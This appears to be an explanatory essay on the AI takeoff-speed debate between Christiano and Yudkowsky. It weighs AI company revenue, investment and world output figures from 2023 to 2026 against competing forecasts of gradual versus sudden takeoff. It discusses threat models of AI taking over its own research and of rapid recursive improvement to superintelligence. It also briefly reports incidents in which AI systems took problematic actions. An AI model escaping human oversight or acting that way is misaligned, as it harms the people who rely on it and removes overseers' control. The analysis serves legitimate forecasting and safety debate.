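### Where the plateau lies

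Byrnes then suggested that AI short of AGI might eventually matter as much as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. He thought the internet alone was worth more than $10 trillion to the economy, though Christiano doubted this. AI on that scale would have an enormous effect by ordinary standards, but it would not change how Byrnes thought about AGI. He cared whether takeoff was gradual because small failures might then give useful warning of large ones, and because AGI might then arrive in a world so different that present plans would make no sense. Language models could become as important as the internet without either of these being true.

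Christiano did not object to the idea of a plateau, but he asked how high it would be. Would it be no evidence if language models reached $10 billion, or $100 billion? If Byrnes placed the plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he asked, "What principle makes an impact of $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible?" Unless people who expect a plateau say in advance what level would make them revise their view, they can place it just above whatever AI is earning.

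Byrnes began with the low end, arguing that it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. Translation was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using a free translation website in the 1990s even though it was bad. He concluded that gradualists were making an obvious prediction of more than $1 billion and a controversial one of more than $100 trillion, and that only the controversial one could be used to distinguish between the views. He admitted that he was guessing at what people would have said earlier.

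The written record partly supports Byrnes, since Yudkowsky had already mentioned the possibility of a romantic chatbot industry a hundred times that size in 2021. If everybody expected at least $1 billion, the second row of the last table applies, and Christiano's ratio at that level falls from 1.5 to 1. This point helps the discontinuity view much less as revenue grows. Even if everybody expected the first billion, $1 trillion without a takeoff would give a ratio of 4.

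Christiano answered by pointing to the kind of work that earned the revenue. He did not think anyone could have known beforehand that software trained to imitate human behavior would answer customers, write marketing copy or help programmers. In 2023 he thought it was still unclear whether such software would find difficult bugs, draw the diagrams for a research paper or propose plausible designs for neural networks. A fundamental divide between this software and real intelligence could have put any of these tasks out of the software's reach. Each task that AI learned to do ruled out some of the places where the divide might have been, and he treated revenue as a rough measure of how many it had learned. He warned that people who were "shameless enough" could always say in hindsight that each achievement had needed no real thought.

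Byrnes agreed that everyone surprised by language models, including himself, should change their minds. But he thought the billion dollars gave them no further reason to do so. It was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and he was mostly surprised that it was so low.

This is a good objection to counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has seen what a model can do has already seen most of what causes its sales. Revenue still adds something, because a demonstration does not show whether a system with faults is worth paying for. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2021 that a nearly complete AI product might earn almost nothing, and only customers could test that. Sales add very little to the demonstrations as evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

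After some days of thought, Byrnes said he expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly assisted skilled people without replacing them. He withheld many of the details and said he could be completely wrong. He thought the models recombined ideas that people had already had, and were poor at inventing new ones, noticing their own contradictions, and keeping what they learned. In his view they could do a little of this, but errors would build up if they ran on their own results indefinitely.

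He expected the discontinuity to come from a future system that would do these things well enough to keep going, and would learn more and more without people, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had by playing against itself. He guessed that once people widely knew how to build such a system, one far beyond human ability might follow within a couple of years. He developed this position further in essays in 2025.

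Byrnes's claim of a plateau would be refuted by language models that replaced skilled people or that worked out new ideas for long periods without help. The claim is about what AI can do and sets no revenue threshold, so a very profitable assistant would not contradict it.

### Two hypotheses about deep learning

Part of the exchange was about whether making deep learning systems larger would be enough to transform the world, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff would be. Byrnes said there was not much evidence on this yet. He thought an ordinary person would be astonished to hear that anyone had direct evidence that language models would lead to something bigger than electricity, airplanes, computer chips and the internet combined.

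Christiano replied that a claim can be astonishing and still have evidence behind it. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain to come first if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and considered 25% a generous estimate of the chance of such growth if they were not. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said his own estimate of the chance that larger deep learning systems would lead to transformation soon had risen from 25% to 50%, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, a factor of 3.

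This ratio is stronger than the 3/2 from the revenue calculation, but it compares different hypotheses. Someone could become convinced that deep learning leads to AGI and still expect a sudden jump at the end. If the evidence also persuades them that AGI is near, they would expect weaker AI to have less time to spread through the economy, which makes a fast takeoff by Christiano's four-year test more likely. The factor of 4 therefore can't replace the 3/2, or be multiplied by it, to measure support for a gradual takeoff.

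### Weak and strong cognition

Another commenter explained why someone might believe that AI short of AGI has a ceiling and still not treat revenue as relevant. In this view, there is a weak kind of mental work that can do useful things but never grows into general intelligence, and a strong kind that does. How much the weak kind can achieve depends on its particular abilities. Estimating revenue from those abilities requires further assumptions about markets and customers, which can be wrong even if the division between the two kinds is correct.

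High chatbot revenue therefore counts against the theory only if the chatbots' output shows something that weak cognition should not have been able to do. Otherwise, someone who holds the theory has learned only that weak cognition sells better than expected. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had reacted in this second way, becoming less sure how much money weak cognition could make, a subject on which he had never claimed much certainty, without changing his mind about the division.

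The commenter accepted that the gradualist view deserved some credit for having given a higher probability to what had happened. They also accepted Christiano's ratio of 4, which is two "bits" of evidence (each bit is a factor of 2). But they did not see this as a problem, because someone who thinks a fast takeoff is by far the most likely outcome can accept two bits of evidence and still think so. A ratio of 4 would lower a probability of 99%, for example, to 96%. Critics might reasonably say that such a person had been too confident to begin with, and the commenter had some sympathy with this, but they rejected the charge that such a person had failed to respond to evidence.

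Christiano had three answers. He said that people who believed in the division had been surprised by what language models could do, not only by what they earned, and had made concrete forecasts that turned out wrong. He had also seen only vague accounts of the division, and wanted a list of tasks that language models would be unable to do. Finally, he thought a factor of 2 was about as much evidence as one normally gets when choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. Someone who is 99.9% confident in a view and waits for a decisive refutation will ignore many small ones. Ten factors of 2 would bring that confidence down to 50%, he said, so "you can't just go around ignoring a couple of them every few years!"

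The arithmetic is right, since 999 to 1 divided by 1,024 is nearly 1 to 1. But revenue could not supply all ten factors. With Christiano's own spread, revenue reaching $1 trillion yields a ratio of only 6, and the ratio does not reach 1,024 until AI is earning about $9.9 trillion. The rest would have to come from other evidence, such as failed forecasts about what language models could do. Christiano believed that such evidence existed but did not set it out in the note.

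His request for a list of impossible tasks was the more useful challenge. The commenter's defense works only if someone can state the limits of weak cognition before AI passes them. The commenter named none in the reply, and without stated limits, neither revenue nor ability can count as evidence against the division. Byrnes's account of what language models lacked was incomplete but came much closer to meeting the request.

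### Kokotajlo: the evidence is only that AGI has not come yet

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's ratio of about 1.5 but explained it more simply. Yudkowsky had thought that AGI might exist by now and Christiano had not, so its absence favored Christiano over Yudkowsky. It favored people who think AGI is impossible by the same factor. On this reading, the billion dollars in revenue only indicates how much of AI's development has passed without a takeoff.

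Kokotajlo did not think Yudkowsky expected weaker AI to be useless. As he understood the view, revenue before AGI would grow, perhaps at the rate seen so far, until somebody built AGI and takeoff began. Takeoff could begin when AI was already a ten-trillion-dollar industry, though it would probably begin earlier. AI might have little effect before takeoff because it had too little time, not because it was weak.

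Christiano said that whether Kokotajlo's description was correct depended on what "now" meant. If it meant the year 2023, he was not sure that he and Yudkowsky had disagreed. He had given a 5% chance in 2010, and a 2% chance in 2018, that AI able to transform the world would exist by 2023. If "now" meant the time when AI earned about $1 billion a year, he agreed with the description. But he could also describe the same disagreement as one about the impact of weak AI, which Yudkowsky expected to be very small and Christiano expected to be large.

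He also thought Kokotajlo's wording might mislead people about dates by suggesting that Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner, since AGI might appear at any moment. But if weak AI has little impact, it also attracts less investment and speeds up research less, which could delay AGI. Kokotajlo was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did expect AGI sooner.

The two descriptions give different results when revenue rises quickly. Suppose a person in 2023 thought takeoff was equally likely at any time in the next twenty years, regardless of AI revenue, and a rival was sure it would come later. If AI revenue grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in three years without a takeoff, the first person's forecast has lost three twentieths of its probability, and the ratio against them is 20/17, or about 1.2. If the same growth takes ten years, the ratio is 2. In Christiano's calculation, the ratio is 2 in both cases.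 A very fast rise in revenue is weaker evidence against a forecast about dates than a slow one, because fewer years have passed without a jump.

Short timelines also make the gradualist view harder to defend. If world output were to double in 2030 alone, Christiano's test would require it to double over some earlier four-year period, such as 2026 to 2029. An earlier online commenter reported that he had said AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, and invited him to correct this if it was wrong.

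Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the old argument and publish forecasts using a shared mathematical model, with settings such as the computing power needed to train AGI. He posted his own most likely scenario, in which strongly superhuman AI arrived by mid-2027. He thought the real economy would change somewhat more slowly than in the model, because of regulation and the tedious work of putting AI to use.

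Another commenter agreed that time was the limit, and added that sales before AGI are little evidence of how fast AI will improve after it, because nobody can observe that rate until AGI exists.

Nathan Helm-Burger, a reader, shared Christiano's impression of what the other side had predicted. He recalled that Yudkowsky and his institute had often stressed a takeoff that would arrive before narrow AI had changed the world much. He thought Yudkowsky's views had since moved toward Christiano's and that Yudkowsky should say so. Helm-Burger was relying on memory and included no quotations.

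Helm-Burger also said that Christiano had been proved right, which was premature. In 2023, $1 billion was about a thousandth of one percent of world output. And Helm-Burger himself still expected that AI could begin improving itself without human help and quickly get out of control. He guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, might be able to start this process, although he was far from certain. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and no runaway followed.

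### The reply that the trigger was always AI research

A new kind of language model revived the argument in autumn 2024. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, or "chain of thought", before it answers. The online discussion *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* began from the claim that such models make a jump less likely. It rests on a simple formula:

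performance = log(training compute) + log(inference compute)

Training compute is the computing power used to build a model, and inference compute is the computing power the model uses to answer. If the formula is right, multiplying either by a hundred improves the model's abilities by the same amount. A company could then learn what its next model will be able to do by letting the current one think for a hundred times as long. Dangerous abilities would first appear in a slow and expensive form, as Christiano had argued in 2018 that the ability to learn anything would.

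Several readers doubted this. One said that no amount of thinking would enable GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to solve problems from a difficult school mathematics contest. Another compared AI with people, saying that someone who has failed to solve a problem in twenty years will probably not solve it in forty. The same reader estimated that language models produce text about 300 times as fast as a person reasons in an eight-hour working day. If so, a model able to do a piece of research would probably do it faster than a human, and the slow stage might hardly exist. A third pointed out that a better design could be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, all at once. The formula describes progress with existing designs, so it gives no upper limit on progress in general.

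In a separate online exchange, one participant disputed that smooth progress so far was a problem for the discontinuity view. They said that anyone who expected sudden change had expected it when AI became good enough to do AI research and improve itself. They admitted that the smoothness had been "mildly surprising", but said that most of the debate had not been about it and that they knew of nobody who had made strong predictions about this period.

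The record supports the claim about the trigger. Good's 1965 argument began with a machine that could design better machines, and in 2008 Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could rewrite the standard AI textbook, so nobody invented this trigger to explain away chatbot sales. The claim that nobody made strong predictions is less accurate. Yudkowsky guessed in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would come before AI pushed most people out of work, and in 2021 he firmly predicted that world output would stay on trend. Both predictions were about the years before a jump, and chatbot revenue contradicted neither.

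People who expect a sudden jump and admit that smooth progress surprised them should become slightly less confident in their theory. Someone who would have given smooth progress an even chance should halve the odds they assign to a sudden jump, which is close to what Christiano had asked people to concede. The full reduction applies only to those who were also surprised.

The participant was willing to bet against Christiano at two to one, which suggests they were about two-thirds confident that his main predictions would fail. They thought AI was growing more powerful much faster than it was creating economic value, and that AI research done by AI would widen the gap. This view is supported by a reader's earlier point in the chain-of-thought discussion that the first practical job an AI company will give a very clever AI is the company's own work. The most important use of AI might then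 bring in no revenue, which is the accounting problem Christiano had noticed in 2023.

The participant's opponent replied that AI was already doing AI research by helping to design chips, writing code and producing training data. The participant agreed that a "tiny bit" of this was happening but thought that the chip results were exaggerated, that training data was a narrow case, and that the amount of code AI writes was a poor measure of how much research it does. The opponent guessed that AI was automating closer to 20% than 1% of their own work, and could not imagine a "magical threshold" between 99.99% and 100% at which everything would suddenly take off.

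A simple calculation shows how both could be partly right. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

When AI does 20% of the research work, the speed-up is 1.25 times. At 90% it is 10 times, at 99% it is 100 times and at 99.99% it is 10,000 times. No single step is special, but nearly all the acceleration comes at the end, after a long period in which AI does more and more of the work and research goes only a little faster. Real research also needs experiments and computing power, which would keep the speed-up well below these figures.

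The participant accepted that it was "all a matter of degree" and returned to Christiano's test. They would be somewhat surprised if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster. They thought this acceleration would probably happen when people were no longer part of the process. They did not say what share of AI research would have to be done by machines before the absence of a jump began to count against this view.

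## 2025 and 2026: revenue and growth against both sides' figures

To compare the two views, Christiano used AI revenue in 2023, and guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies that mainly sell such systems, had a combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion. Revenue had grown faster than most people expected, but world output was still nowhere near the four-year doubling that gradualists predict.

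### What the AI companies earn

Anthropic's figures are better documented because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot.

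Booked revenue is more reliable. Nolan (2026) gives it for the latest quarters in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Rijo (2026) gives the first-half totals in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, and Mills (2026) gives the 2025 total in *Scoop*. Subtracting these figures gives revenue for the two quarters in between.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
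|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

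OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks, and they conflict. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target. But in late September Mills had reported almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Mills called this "annual recurring revenue", which excludes one-off sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*. Excluding those sales would make Mills's figure lower than annualized revenue, so the difference in measures can't explain the gap.

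OpenAI's booked revenue fits the lower figure better. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a quarterly total equivalent to $40 billion a year. If Mills was right, annualized revenue was already about $41 billion when the quarter began and rose steeply from there, so revenue for the quarter should have been well over $10 billion.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together, which removes the effect of Anthropic taking customers from OpenAI. The chart, made for the research group Epoch AI, puts the total at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and its growth in the first part of 2026 was equivalent to 7.5 times a year. You and Bye point out that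 technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

The pace has since dropped. In Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), an unnamed source put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Rising from $65 billion to $81 billion in three months is equivalent to growing about 2.4-fold a year.

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Google and Microsoft also sell a great deal of AI, but within much larger businesses, so their AI revenue is hard to isolate. Figures in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), imply total AI revenue of around $500 billion a year under the broadest assumptions.

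### Sales, costs and investment

Broad totals can count the same money more than once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law firm pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays $70 of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $50. The three companies' sales total $220, but the only customer outside the AI industry paid $100. Chip sales measure how much the industry is building, so adding them to chatbot sales overstates how much customers are buying. The $131 billion largely avoids double counting, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the computing and sell the result. The $500 billion probably doesn't, if it includes computing that cloud companies sell to those two.

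Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ehsan notes that Amazon does not say how much of this came from Anthropic, and that nobody can easily tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, puts the AI build-out at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, highways or electrification took in their time. In an economy the size of America's, a little over $30 trillion, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion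 Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Whether this spending pays off depends on future sales. Bernstein and Cummings compare several independent estimates of the revenue needed to justify it, and the estimates roughly agree. By 2030, companies would need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of AI revenue every year, which is five to six times what they earn now.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. These results are far from the "absurd profits" that Christiano described in 2018, but they don't refute him, because he was writing about the last six months before an AI that could take over the world.

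### The forecasts of revenue and investment

The table compares what Christiano and Yudkowsky said about revenue and investment with the record so far.

| Forecast or remark | Record by late 2026 | Who has done better |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021: the coding tool Codex starts below $10 million a year and doubles yearly | A rival tool earned $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 | Neither |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: nearly complete AI is "economically almost worthless" | Sales of $131 billion a year for AI with known faults | Christiano |
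| Christiano, 2021: AI revenue could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars | About $500 billion on a broad count | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: a large AI industry without AGI would be "mildly but not too surprising" | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in 2026 | Christiano, slightly |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: trillions in AI investment and revenue are "pretty darn prohibited" | Revenue is well short of $1 trillion, but investment is much closer | Undecided |
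| Christiano, 2023: revenue reaches $10 billion within two or three years | OpenAI and Anthropic passed it during 2025 | Christiano |

Christiano was right that coding tools would become valuable, but much too cautious about how fast. If Codex had been earning $10 million a year in September 2021 and its revenue had doubled every year, it would have been earning about $210 million a year by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code, released to the public in May 2025, was earning $2.5 billion a year by that month, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled*. That is about twelve times the Codex projection. Other coding tools had been on sale for years before Claude Code, so sales of coding tools as a group must have risen more smoothly than Claude Code's.

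Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for refusing to rule out a sudden leap in coding tools. But he gave no figure and allowed for stagnation too, so he was unlikely to be wrong.

The sales count more clearly against his comparison of nearly complete AI to an almost worthless self-driving car. Customers now pay for AI that its makers know is unreliable. Mills mentions that the leading AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their systems took steps that reasonable researchers would call problematic. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. The comparison may still hold for work in which a single mistake is disastrous, but a programmer can check an AI's code before using it.

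The remark about trillions can be tested by 2030. If the industry earns the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion that its spending requires, and there has been no takeoff, both investment and revenue will have reached the level that Yudkowsky called "prohibited". If revenue falls far short, many investors will lose money. That would fit his expectations but would not refute the gradualist view, because AI could still transform the economy later.

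The other sign that Yudkowsky had accepted in advance was spending on a single AGI project. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $70 billion a year. If the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favor rises from 1 at $50 billion to Yudkowsky's figure of 20 at $10 trillion, increasing by the same proportion each time spending doubles, it is about 1.2 at $70 billion. Using the $451.6 billion that Anthropic has committed through 2030 instead gives about 3.5. Both ratios are rough, since much of this money pays for serving customers and Anthropic hasn't yet spent most of what it has committed.

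In December 2024, an experienced forecaster predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI would be about $17 billion a year later. It was $30.5 billion. The same person overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark, or standard test of ability, in the survey. The starting figure for revenue may have been too low, which would explain part of the error. Still, revenue in 2025 exceeded this person's expectations while test scores fell short, the opposite of what one would expect if AI's earnings were lagging behind its abilities.

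### The revenue calculation with current figures

Christiano's 2023 calculation spread the possible starting points of a sudden takeoff evenly over AI revenues from $10 million to $10 trillion, counted in factors of ten. On that assumption, AI's chance of reaching $131 billion without a takeoff was

(13 − 11.12) / 6 = 31%

where 11.12 is the base-10 logarithm of $131 billion. If the gradualist view made this outcome certain, the likelihood ratio in its favor is now 1 divided by 0.31, or 3.2, up from 1.5 in 2023. A person who was 90% confident in the discontinuity view, and considered only these two views, should now be 74% confident. At 99%, the new figure is 97%.

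The dispute over OpenAI's revenue hardly matters, because only factors of ten have much effect. The ratio is 3.0 with the two companies' booked revenue for the third quarter and 3.3 with Mills's higher figure for OpenAI. Which sales to include matters more, since using the broad total of $500 billion raises the ratio to 4.6.

Yudkowsky never agreed to Christiano's range. His 2021 remarks allowed for a $100 billion industry in romantic chatbots alone. One way to represent them is to assume he gave AI an even chance of passing $100 billion before takeoff. The second and third rows of the next table use this assumption but give different weight to his remark about trillions. The last row represents someone who always expected AI to earn at least $100 billion before takeoff.

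| When takeoff might begin, on the discontinuity view | Ratio for the gradualist view at $131 billion | At $500 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Half below $100 billion, half from there to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Half below $100 billion, half from there to $1 trillion | 2.3 | 6.6 | View refuted |
| All from $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |

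The answers differ because each forecast has lost only the probability it placed below today's revenue. That share is 69% for Christiano's range, 53% for the second row and 6% for the last row. How a person spread the rest will matter later, as the third row shows. Someone who ruled out $1 trillion before takeoff has so far lost only a little more probability than someone who allowed for $10 trillion, but could lose much more over the next few years of growth.

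Christiano's range gave AI a one-in-three chance of passing $100 billion, which is also a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky's "mildly but not too surprising". If Yudkowsky meant that, his ratio is also 3.2.

All of these ratios measure AI progress by revenue. Counting the years without AGI instead, as Kokotajlo preferred, still gives a ratio of only about 1.2 for someone who in 2023 thought takeoff equally likely at any time in the next twenty years. The larger ratios apply if that person expected little impact from early AI because they thought weak AI would be useless, and the smaller one applies if they thought AGI would arrive before weak AI had time to spread.

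For someone who shared Yudkowsky's stated expectations in 2021, a likelihood ratio of between two and three against the discontinuity view seems about right. That would lower 90% confidence in the view to between 75% and 82%, a real loss, but a person who was convinced of it would still believe it.

### Growth in output

World output must grow by 19% a year to double in four years. It grew by an average of 3.2% a year from 2010 to 2019, according to United Nations figures, and is now about $111 trillion. Growth of 19% would add $21 trillion in one year, about 160 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which equals 0.12% of world output. Even if the broad total of $500 billion had all arisen in one year and replaced no other spending, it would have raised world output by less than half a percent.

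Yudkowsky's prediction of "business-as-usual" output has held so far. This does little to favor his view over Christiano's, because Christiano also expected little effect on total output until AI was close to transforming the economy. Gradualists have been right about revenue, but they have not yet passed or failed the test they chose.

Christiano expected hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10–20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. A tenth of world output is $11 trillion, about 22 times the broad estimate of today's AI revenue. If revenue grew 2.4 times a year, it would reach that level in about three and a half years. If AI takes over its own research before then, Christiano's forecast will probably have failed.

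AI's effect on output is hard to see partly because the industry is small, and partly because of how GDP treats sales to businesses. These make up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to AlgeriaTech. Statisticians do not simply add such sales to GDP. When a law firm buys AI services, they count as a cost of producing legal advice. If the firm pays for them by spending less on something else and produces the same advice, GDP stays the same. It rises only if the firm produces more or better advice, or if the people and money it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

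The size of the sectors where AI sells best also limits its effect on output. In 2021 Shulman estimated American software at nearly $500 billion a year, which is about 1.6% of the present economy. If AI did all of that work for free, the programmers could move to other jobs and produce roughly that much again. This would raise output once by about 1.6%, spread over the years the change took. Larger gains would have to come from software that was previously too expensive to write, and from the firms that use it. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that a great increase in programming would raise world output much.

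Firms also take time to change how they work. Ordinary growth of 3% a year raises output by about 13% over four years, so AI would have to raise it by a further 78% for output to double. If only half the economy adopted AI, the adopters would have to produce about two and a half times as much as before. Anthropic's sales show how quickly thousands of companies have bought AI services, which an office can do in an afternoon, but reorganizing a hospital or a factory around AI takes much longer. The speed of sales is therefore good evidence against the idea that firms will wait years to buy new AI, but poor evidence that their output will soon multiply.

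Some of AI's benefits aren't counted in output. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, although customers were getting at least as much for their money. The consumer surveys described earlier found a surplus about twelve times as large as consumers' spending. If every dollar of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue brought twelve dollars of unmeasured benefit, which is surely too generous for sales to businesses, the total would be about $1.7 trillion, or 1.5% of world output, so unmeasured benefits can't amount to a four-year doubling of output.

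A new data center counts toward GDP as investment in the year it is built, minus the value of any imported chips, even if no customer ever uses it. This investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If a country increased its data center spending from 2.6% of GDP to 3.6%, growth that year would be about one percentage point higher, before subtracting imports. If spending then stayed at 3.6%, the extra growth would end. A building boom can therefore raise growth for a few years without AI making anyone more productive, but it could not by itself bring growth anywhere near 19%.

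### Why fast progress makes a four-year doubling less likely to come first

Rapid growth in AI revenue is evidence for the gradualist view in Christiano's calculation, but it also makes his four-year test harder to pass. The faster a small industry grows, the less time it takes to go from being too small to affect world output to dominating it.

The next table starts from today's figures, $131 billion of AI revenue in a world economy of $111 trillion. As in the earlier example with invented figures, everything else grows by 3% a year and AI's revenue adds to it. The table uses four growth rates that the AI companies have recorded since 2024.

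| Yearly growth of AI revenue | When the companies grew at this pace | Years until a one-year doubling of world output begins | World growth over the four years before it | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 9.0 | 256% | Slow |
| 3.1 times | Both companies, 2024 | 6.0 | 110% | Slow, narrowly |
| 4.7 times | Both companies, 2025 | 3.8 | 53% | Fast |
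| 7.5 times | Both companies, January to August 2026 | 2.5 | 32% | Fast |

The dividing line is still about 3.2 times a year, because it does not depend on how large AI is at the start. The two companies grew slightly slower than that in 2024 and much faster in 2025. If their latest pace lasts, they would fall below the line again.

None of this is a forecast, because very fast growth nearly always slows as a company gets larger. If AI levels off at a few trillion dollars a year, there will be no takeoff, gradual or sudden. The simple calculation also leaves out productivity gains from AI, which would help the gradualist case, and slow adoption, which would hurt it. If firms need five years to reorganize around the AI of 2026 and far more powerful AI arrives in three, growth could go from ordinary to explosive without an intermediate stage.

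Progress in AI's abilities has shortened the time available for that stage. When Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, Christiano said that an AI gold medal by 2025 would be significant evidence against his picture of smooth progress, and might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. AI did win gold by then. In a recent online exchange, one participant argued that anyone in 2021 who had known this, and that such capable models would be widely available, would have been surprised that the four-year doubling was still an open question. The participant thought AI's economic effects looked small relative to its abilities, and that this favored Yudkowsky.

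Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's view implied much lower revenue than AI companies were earning. Christiano seemed to have expected AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before it could easily take over the world. The participant doubted that revenue would get that high but thought it would probably pass $1 trillion. Counting in factors of ten, that would still be closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's.

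Christiano's numbers allow a rough comparison of these two pieces of evidence. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% multiplies its odds by 2.3, while the revenue calculation divides the odds of the discontinuity view by 3.2. If hard takeoff means the same thing in both calculations, together they favor the gradualist view by a factor of only about 1.4.

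## 2025 and 2026: which versions of the discontinuity view are affected

The revenue calculation treats the discontinuity view as one hypothesis, but people who expect a jump disagree about what will cause it. Some expect a new kind of algorithm, some expect present systems to cross a threshold of generality as they improve, and others expect AI to take over AI research. How useful AI should be before the jump depends on the cause, so the same sales figures can greatly weaken one version of the view and barely affect another.

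### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes told Christiano in 2023 that chatbots were not an early form of AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain. Its design fits in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets. People can also found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever do this without human help, but he expects somebody to find an algorithm that can.

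He guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip and a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Getting to superintelligence from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI might take up to 30 person-years of research and up to two years. As he reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

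Byrnes expects such a short transition because the new AI would learn mainly by working things out for itself, as a brain does and as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. A language model becomes capable quickly by copying human text, but then has trouble going beyond what people know. Reaching human level without relying on imitation is hard, but Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep the AI from becoming superintelligent would already have kept it from using language or doing work that language models can't, so its developers would have solved most of the problem of building superintelligence by the time the AI impressed anyone.

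This version doesn't need recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think a system's resistance to improvement will be high, but the effort put into improving it will grow even faster. Byrnes expects low resistance, so a small team could cause the jump with ordinary effort. AI that was good at research would only speed up an already short transition.

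On Byrnes's view, language models could become much better, cheaper and more widespread without bringing the jump any closer. Brain-like AI would earn very little until shortly before the jump. Its developers would need few chips, so they would have little reason to seek revenue, and their engineers could do more by improving the current model than by preparing it for sale. Byrnes allows that an early version might be profitable in robotics, but he doesn't expect anything like Christiano's four-year doubling. Sales of language models therefore barely test his view, but several years of large sales of brain-like AI would be strong evidence against it.

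Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a form of Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions come first. He expected someone to build an inefficient version of the new algorithm, run it in a huge data center, and perhaps combine it with language models. He thought this system would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

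Byrnes had anticipated this reply. He argued that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new AI from becoming superintelligent, even after it could do impressive things and people had put hundreds of person-years of work into it. He couldn't think of such a bottleneck. Greenblatt suggested poor efficiency, since an early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to learn the same things, and closing that gap would take a while.

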